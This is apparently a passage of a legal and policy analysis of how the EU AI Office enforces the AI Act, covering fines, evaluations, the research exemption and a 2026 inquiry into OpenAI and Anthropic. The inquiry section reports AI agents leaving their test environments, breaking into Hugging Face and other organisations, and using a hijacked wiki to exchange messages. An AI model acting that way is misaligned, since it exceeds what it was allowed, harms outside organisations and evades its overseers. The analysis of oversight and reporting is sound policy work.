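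The Commission may appoint outside experts to carry out an evaluation. It can choose members of the Scientific Panel directly, select others through an open call or hire them through public procurement. To judge their independence, it must consider whether they share owners, managers, staff or resources with a provider, and whether they have had a contract with any provider in at least the previous 12 months. Such a contract does not automatically disqualify an expert. A ban would shrink an already small pool, since many people who can test frontier models have worked for the companies that build them. Experts must also sign a declaration of interests and keep the provider's information secure. A provider can object to an expert, but the objection is a ground for ending the appointment only if the provider proves "manifestly and unequivocally" that the expert does not meet the criteria.

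### Measures, commitments and urgent orders

If the Commission finds a problem, *Article 93* allows it to request three kinds of measure from the provider. It can ask the provider to comply with Article 53 and Article 54, which requires companies outside the EU to appoint a representative in the Union. It can ask the provider to reduce a systemic risk if an evaluation has raised a "serious and substantiated concern". It can also ask the provider to restrict the model's availability, withdraw it from the market or recall it. Although the Act calls these "requests", a provider that ignores one can face a fine.

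The first of these does not cover Article 55. To make a provider improve its safety work, the Commission must therefore either evaluate the model and establish a serious concern, restrict the model, or fine the provider for the infringement. The Commission can also secure improvements by agreement. If the provider of a model with systemic risk offers to reduce the risk during a structured dialogue, the Commission can make the offer legally binding and end its action. It can reopen proceedings if the provider breaks its promise, if the decision relied on wrong information, or if the model's risks change significantly. Lawfare compares this with EU competition law, under which companies often settle a case by changing their behaviour without a finding that they broke the law.

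In urgent cases the Commission can order interim measures, such as keeping a model off the market, before it opens proceedings. It needs initial evidence of an infringement and must find a risk of serious damage to health, safety or another public interest that the Act protects. This is the fastest way to stop a dangerous model, but it may also be the easiest to challenge, because Articles 91 to 93 do not mention interim measures and the Commission created them in its own implementing regulation.

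### The provider's defence

Before it imposes a fine, the Commission must send the provider its preliminary findings and give it at least 21 days to respond. The response can be up to 50 pages long, not counting annexes of evidence. The provider can ask for more time if it gives good reasons. Twenty-one days is short for a dispute about how a company tested a frontier model, so the Commission's willingness to extend the deadline will matter.

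Once the provider has the findings, it can also ask to see the file. It receives every document that the findings mention, with other companies' business secrets removed. Only named outside lawyers, economists and technical experts may see the complete documents, and they may not share them with the provider. The Commission does not disclose its internal papers or its correspondence with national authorities. Providers also have the procedural rights in the EU's general law on market surveillance, according to a recital reproduced in Springlex (2024).

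The Commission has five years from an infringement to impose a fine. If the infringement is continuing, the period starts when the infringement ends. Each formal step, such as an information request or an invitation to a structured dialogue, restarts the period, but the total cannot normally exceed ten years. The period pauses while a case about the decision is before the Court of Justice of the European Union, which can cancel, reduce or increase the fine.

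### Fines for model providers

*Article 101* of the AI Act caps fines at 3% of the provider's worldwide turnover in the previous financial year or €15 million, whichever is higher. The €15 million cap therefore applies to providers with turnover below €500 million.

| Worldwide turnover | 3% of turnover | Maximum fine | Maximum as a share of turnover |
|---|---|---|---|
| €200 million | €6 million | €15 million | 7.5% |
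| €500 million | €15 million | €15 million | 3% |
| €50 billion | €1.5 billion | €1.5 billion | 3% |

The cap is therefore highest for small providers relative to their size. When setting a fine, the Commission must keep it proportionate and consider the nature, gravity and duration of the infringement. It must also show that the provider acted intentionally or negligently. The maximum percentage is lower than the 6% of turnover allowed under the Digital Services Act and the 4% allowed under the EU's data protection law.

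Article 101 applies the same cap, 3% of turnover, to providers that refuse to supply information, give misleading answers or refuse access to a model as it does to other infringements. Lawfare gives a lower maximum for refusing information or access, 1% of turnover or €7.5 million, which does not appear in Article 101. Those figures match Article 99(5), which covers misleading information about AI systems. For a company with a turnover of €50 billion, the maximum fine would be €1.5 billion at 3% and €500 million at 1%. Under the lower cap, a company that feared a damaging evaluation could have saved money by refusing access.

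### AI systems under the Digital Omnibus

The Digital Omnibus gave the Office exclusive competence over two kinds of AI systems. The first is systems built on a GPAI model by the model's provider or another company in the same corporate group. The second is AI systems that are, or form part of, a very large online platform or search engine under the Digital Services Act. For the platforms, the Office starts from the risk assessments and audits they already carry out under that Act. It can use information from one regime in the other only if the company agrees.

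Parliament and the Council left some systems in the first group to other authorities. These include AI in products covered by EU safety legislation (such as medical devices), AI used in critical infrastructure and the administration of justice, and certain systems used by police, border authorities and financial institutions. A business that merely uses another company's chatbot also remains under national supervision.

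Any person or organisation can use a European Commission tool to complain about a system within the Office's competence. A national authority that suspects an infringement can ask the Office to investigate. The Office must reply within four months and give reasons if it declines. This duty is firmer than the one it has towards the Scientific Panel.

The Office can order a company to explain its system, give access to it and preserve data. It can also enter business premises in the EU, copy records, question staff and seal rooms, with police help if the company resists. Where national law requires a judge's permission, the judge may check that the measures are not arbitrary or excessive, but not whether the inspection is necessary. The Office cannot use these powers outside the EU, which limits their use against companies whose engineers and records are mainly in the United States.

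Fines follow Article 99. They can reach €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover for prohibited practices, €15 million or 3% for most other infringements, and €7.5 million or 1% for misleading information. The higher amount applies to large companies and the lower one to small and medium-sized companies. The Omnibus extended the lower limit to somewhat larger "small mid-caps", except for prohibited practices. Article 101 has no lower limit for smaller companies, so a small company with a turnover of €40 million could face a fine of up to €15 million for failing to document its model, compared with up to €1.2 million under Article 99 for failing to label its chatbot's output.

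The Office can impose periodic penalties of up to 5% of a company's average daily turnover for each day of delay to end a continuing refusal. For a company with an annual turnover of €50 billion, average daily turnover is about €137 million, so the maximum penalty is about €6.8 million a day, or some €205 million over 30 days. Article 101 mentions periodic penalties but sets no rate or grounds for imposing them, so the Commission has no clear basis for using them against a model provider.

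### One company's model and chatbot

Google develops the Gemini models and also offers the Gemini chatbot, so the Office supervises both, under different rules.

| | Gemini model | Gemini chatbot |
|---|---|---|
| Main rules now in force | Documentation, copyright, systemic risk | Prohibited practices, transparency towards users |
| Who can complain formally | Companies that build on the model | Any person or organisation |
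| Technical access | Up to employee level, including weights | Access to the system and explanations of it |
| Inspection of premises | No | Yes, in the EU |
| Binding commitments | Only for systemic risks | For any infringement |
| Maximum fine for a company of Google's size | 3% of turnover | 7% for prohibited practices, 3% for most other infringements |
| Daily penalties | No clear basis | Up to 5% of average daily turnover |

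Suppose the Office suspected that Google had not properly tested whether a Gemini model could help hackers. It would request the test reports and, if they were inadequate, evaluate the model with access to its weights. It could not search Google's offices in Dublin for evidence of this. If the Gemini chatbot failed to tell users that they were talking to an AI where this was not obvious, the Office could inspect those offices and impose daily penalties until Google cooperated.

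The Office would also supervise AI features in Google Search, because Search is a very large search engine. National authorities would generally still supervise tools that other companies built on Gemini.

The two kinds of case can overlap. A chatbot may give dangerous answers because of a flaw in the model or because its provider removed a filter. Under Article 75a(8), the Office may use information from a case about a system only "for the purpose of this Regulation". The AI Act also contains the rules on models, so the Office could probably use evidence from an inspection of the chatbot's provider in a case about the model.

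## The first inquiry, into OpenAI and Anthropic

The AI Office's first known inquiry concerns OpenAI and Anthropic, whose AI agents left their test environments in 2026 and entered other organisations' computer systems. By 6 December 2026 the Commission had sent both companies information requests but had not opened formal proceedings against either. Lawyers disagree about whether the AI Act applies when a model causes harm during a company's internal tests.

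### The incidents of summer 2026

Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and datasets, disclosed on 16 July that an autonomous AI agent had broken into its systems. Five days later OpenAI acknowledged that agents built on two of its models had carried out the break-in during an internal test, as Arnold and Llerena (2026) recount in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*. METR, which evaluates AI models, found in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) that about 700 agents had taken part.

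Anthropic also disclosed in July that its models had gained unauthorised access to three outside organisations during testing, according to The Star's *EU questions dozens of companies using new AI powers* (2026). Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) explains that the instructions described a simulation, but a configuration error had connected the models to the internet.

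Published totals differ because they include different things. Stanciuc (2026), in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*, counts Hugging Face and three other firms, combining OpenAI's one organisation with Anthropic's three. OECD's *OpenAI AI Models Escape Testing Environment, Breach Hugging Face and Other Platforms* (2026), an AI-generated entry in an incident database, lists Hugging Face and four other platforms for OpenAI alone. Anthropic had disclosed four incidents in all by 9 September, so its July figure is also incomplete.

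### What OpenAI reported to the AI Office

OpenAI reported the Hugging Face attack to the AI Office, but apparently filed no formal report on a separate case involving RubyGems, an online software registry. Independent security researchers said in September that OpenAI's agents had targeted the registry in May. OpenAI replied that the agents had used it for harmless tasks and that it could not confirm any attempt to exploit security flaws. A Commission spokesperson said that the Office knew of the case and was in contact with OpenAI, but had received no formal incident report, according to Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité*.

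Sources disagree about whether OpenAI notified the Office of another case, in which its agents took over a dormant German-language wiki and used it for two months to exchange messages. Euractiv reported on 18 September that OpenAI had not. But the Commission spokesman Thomas Regnier had confirmed that a report had arrived, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki*. A named spokesman's confirmation is the better evidence. Regnier would not say when OpenAI sent the report, so outsiders can't tell whether it was on time.

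act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act* quotes the duty in Article 55(1)(c), which is to report serious incidents to the Office "without undue delay". The Code of Practice, which OpenAI has signed, allows five days for cybersecurity breaches and fifteen for serious harm to health, rights, property or the environment. Agents that post 18,000 messages on an abandoned wiki may cause neither. The Act's general definition of a serious incident, quoted by DLA Piper (2025), also depends on harm, such as a death, damage to property or disruption of critical infrastructure. OpenAI could therefore defend a narrow reading of the duty, although an agent that leaves its test environment is a warning even if it does no damage.

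### The information requests

The Commission sent its first information requests in the week of 24 August, about three weeks after its powers took effect. Commissioner Henna Virkkunen confirmed this on 26 August in an interview for the Euractiv article *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*. Some developers of the most advanced models had to explain how they prevent people or AI from stealing a model, how much access they give outside evaluators, what they do with outside safety recommendations, and how they monitor the use of released models.

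Euractiv reported that the Commission also questioned more than 30 companies about copyright. Virkkunen said it had contacted developers that had not published a summary of their training data or had ignored informal questions. MLex gives the same figure, but for requests on safety, security and training combined. The number of companies that had to answer questions on safety is therefore uncertain, and probably much smaller than 30.

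Virkkunen did not name the recipients, but she said the Commission had not written to every provider because it had already been in close dialogue with some. OpenAI was in contact with the Office about Hugging Face, so it could have been among the companies left out of the August round.

On 9 October Virkkunen told the Scientific Panel that the first requests had gone to providers of the most advanced models around the world, and that one subject of the requests was whether models run in environments they cannot break out of. In a speech in Dublin on 14 October, she said the requests covered security, external evaluation and the monitoring of how models are used (Constantin, 2026, *‘AI must remain under human direction’*). She again named no companies.

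Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026), published the same day, named the companies. OpenAI and Anthropic had voluntarily given the AI Office documents about the incidents. According to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Sends Information Requests to OpenAI and Anthropic* (2026), which summarises the Euronews report, the Office judged the documents insufficient and moved from informal talks to formal requests for information.

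It is less clear when the two companies received their requests. Stanciuc dates them to October and, citing Bloomberg's sources, says the Commission wanted more detail on the breaches and on whether they affected organisations based in the EU. Those questions are more specific than the ones Virkkunen described in August, which suggests a second round. But for the October date Stanciuc links to Constantin's article, which describes requests the Commission had already sent and does not date them. The Commission has since confirmed that it sent requests to both companies, but not the date.

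The Scientific Panel was worried about more than these two cases. Its members told Virkkunen that leading companies were building ever more powerful models with inadequate security and safety practices, and that many incidents might go unreported. Virkkunen has similarly said that competition is so fierce that companies do not seem to spend enough time and resources on testing their models (Noovo Info, *L'UE s'inquiète d'une course à l'IA au détriment de la sécurité*, 2026).

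### The position on 6 December 2026

On 4 December Bloomberg reported, citing people familiar with the matter, that the Commission was preparing formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic. According to Stanciuc's account of that report, proceedings could open in December or be delayed to January. A Commission spokesperson told Bloomberg that the Commission had "only sent requests for information" and was assessing the companies' replies. Both statements can be true, since the Commission can prepare a case while it reads the replies.

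Two months earlier, several headlines had announced an investigation, including Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI* ("European Commission launches investigation into Anthropic and OpenAI"). "Investigation" is a fair word in everyday language, because the Office is looking into what happened, but a company that receives an information request is not legally accused of anything. If the Commission opened formal proceedings, it would be announcing that it is pursuing a possible infringement by that company, which could end in a fine.

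The Commission makes the same distinction under the Digital Services Act. On 14 March 2024 it asked eight services, including TikTok, X and Bing, how they were reducing the risks of generative AI before elections, Agence Europe reported. On the same day, the Commission opened a formal investigation of the online retailer AliExpress, according to Business Recorder. Pinsent Masons quoted the Commission as calling the requests an investigatory act that "does not prejudge potential further steps".

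### The dispute over the research exemption

The companies' main defence is likely to be Article 2 of the AI Act. Article 2(6) excludes models and systems that a company develops and puts into service solely for scientific research and development. This is of limited use to companies that build models to sell access to them. Article 2(8) is broader and excludes "any research, testing or development activity" on a model or system before the provider places it on the market or puts it into service, except for testing in real-world conditions.

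Barry Scannell, a partner at the law firm William Fry, told Euronews that the Act "very clearly doesn't apply to the development and testing activity". He said its drafters had not foreseen agents escaping from tests, and that it was a stretch to treat an escape as putting an agent into service. Anselm Küsters of the think tank cep similarly argues in *The OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident* that the incident probably falls outside the reporting duty in Article 55(1)(c), because that duty applies to providers of models on the market and OpenAI was testing an unreleased model internally.

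An anonymous Commission official gave Euronews a different interpretation. The official said the Commission would not enforce the Act during testing, but that the Act becomes enforceable if a model escapes and affects the EU market, as happened at Hugging Face, which has customers in the EU. Euronews reported that the Commission compares this to a virus escaping from a laboratory.

The comparison explains why the EU would want to act, but it fits the Act's definitions poorly. A provider places a model on the market by supplying it for distribution or use in the course of a commercial activity. A provider puts a system into service by supplying the system for first use, or using it itself, for its intended purpose. An agent's escape and attack on another company meets neither definition, even if that company has many European customers.

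The Commission would have difficulty relying on the exception for testing in real-world conditions, even though the agents attacked real companies. Article 3(57) defines such testing as temporary testing of an AI system "for its intended purpose" outside a laboratory or simulated environment, in order to gather data and check that the system complies with the Act. OpenAI and Anthropic had meant to keep their agents inside a test environment, so the Commission would have to persuade a court that a company can conduct real-world testing by accident.

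The Commission has a better argument if the model was already on the market, because Article 2(8) exempts testing only before that point. One of the two models in the Hugging Face case, GPT-5.6 Sol, was already available in Europe. DIGITAL SME's *After an AI broke into Hugging Face* says that OpenAI therefore had duties to secure the model and report serious incidents. Bastians and Herbosch (2026), in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*, also conclude that the incident was reportable, but warn that future incidents may not be.

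OpenAI can reply, as it has said publicly, that the unreleased model was chiefly responsible. The Office would then have to establish what each model did, which requires the company's internal records. The same rule applies to Anthropic's incidents. If a model was already on the EU market when Anthropic tested it, Article 2(8) does not exempt the test.

The Commission could also rely on Article 55(1)(b), which requires providers of models with systemic risk to assess and reduce risks that may stem from "the development, the placing on the market, or the use" of those models. In its guidelines of July 2025, the Commission took the view that a model's lifecycle begins with its large pre-training run, the main stage of training, and includes later development before and after release. Bloomberg's sources appear to be referring to this duty when they say the incidents could count as a failure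 of risk assessment during internal research.

On this reading, an escape is evidence about how well a company controls the risks of developing its models. This reading fits the Office's questions about secure test environments better than the claim that an escape puts a model on the market does. It still would not clearly cover a model that never leaves the laboratory, because the Act's definition of a GPAI model excludes models in research and development. The guidelines are not binding, and the EU's Court of Justice would make the final decision.

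The Hugging Face attack and Anthropic's July disclosure came before 2 August 2026, when the Commission gained its power to fine. OpenAI and Anthropic already had duties under the Act, but they could also object to a fine for conduct that had ended by then. The Commission would have a stronger case if it could show that inadequate testing or reporting continued after that date.

Virkkunen maintains that the existing rules are adequate for rogue agents, according to The News International's *Is Europe ready for rogue AI?* (2026). That is plausible for released models but doubtful for unreleased ones, which are often a company's most capable. Küsters wants the Commission to use the Code of Practice, guidance on Article 55 or a separate mechanism to clarify how companies should report serious incidents in pre-market tests. He points to aviation, where independent accident investigators also examine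 test flights. The Commission could issue guidance quickly, but guidance cannot remove an exemption that Parliament and the Council wrote into the Act.

### The pace compared with the Digital Services Act

The Commission's first case under the Digital Services Act, against X, gives a rough measure of the Office's speed.

| Step | X, Digital Services Act | OpenAI and Anthropic, AI Act |
|---|---|---|
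| Commission can enforce the rules | 25 August 2023 | 2 August 2026 |
| First information request | 12 October 2023, after 48 days | Week of 24 August 2026, after about three weeks (recipients not named) |
| Formal proceedings | 18 December 2023, after 115 days | None by 6 December 2026, after 126 days |
| First fine | December 2025 | None |

The Office was quicker to send its first requests and is now slightly behind on formal proceedings. If it opens them in December, the two timetables will be almost the same. A delay to January would not be surprising either, because the Office must decide whether the Act covers the incidents before it can accuse anyone of breaking the law, and it has few technical staff to examine the replies.

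The Commission's later cases against X are a less useful comparison. In January 2026 it opened a formal investigation of X over its AI tool, Grok, because X had carried doctored sexual images and what may have been child abuse material, according to Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026). By then the Commission had more than two years of experience with X. The images were also on a service Europeans were using, so the Commission did not have to argue about a research exemption.

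In four months, the Office has shown that it will use its power to request information, but it is too early to tell whether it will impose penalties. The Commission fined X almost two years after opening formal proceedings, and at that pace a fine for OpenAI or Anthropic would come in late 2028.
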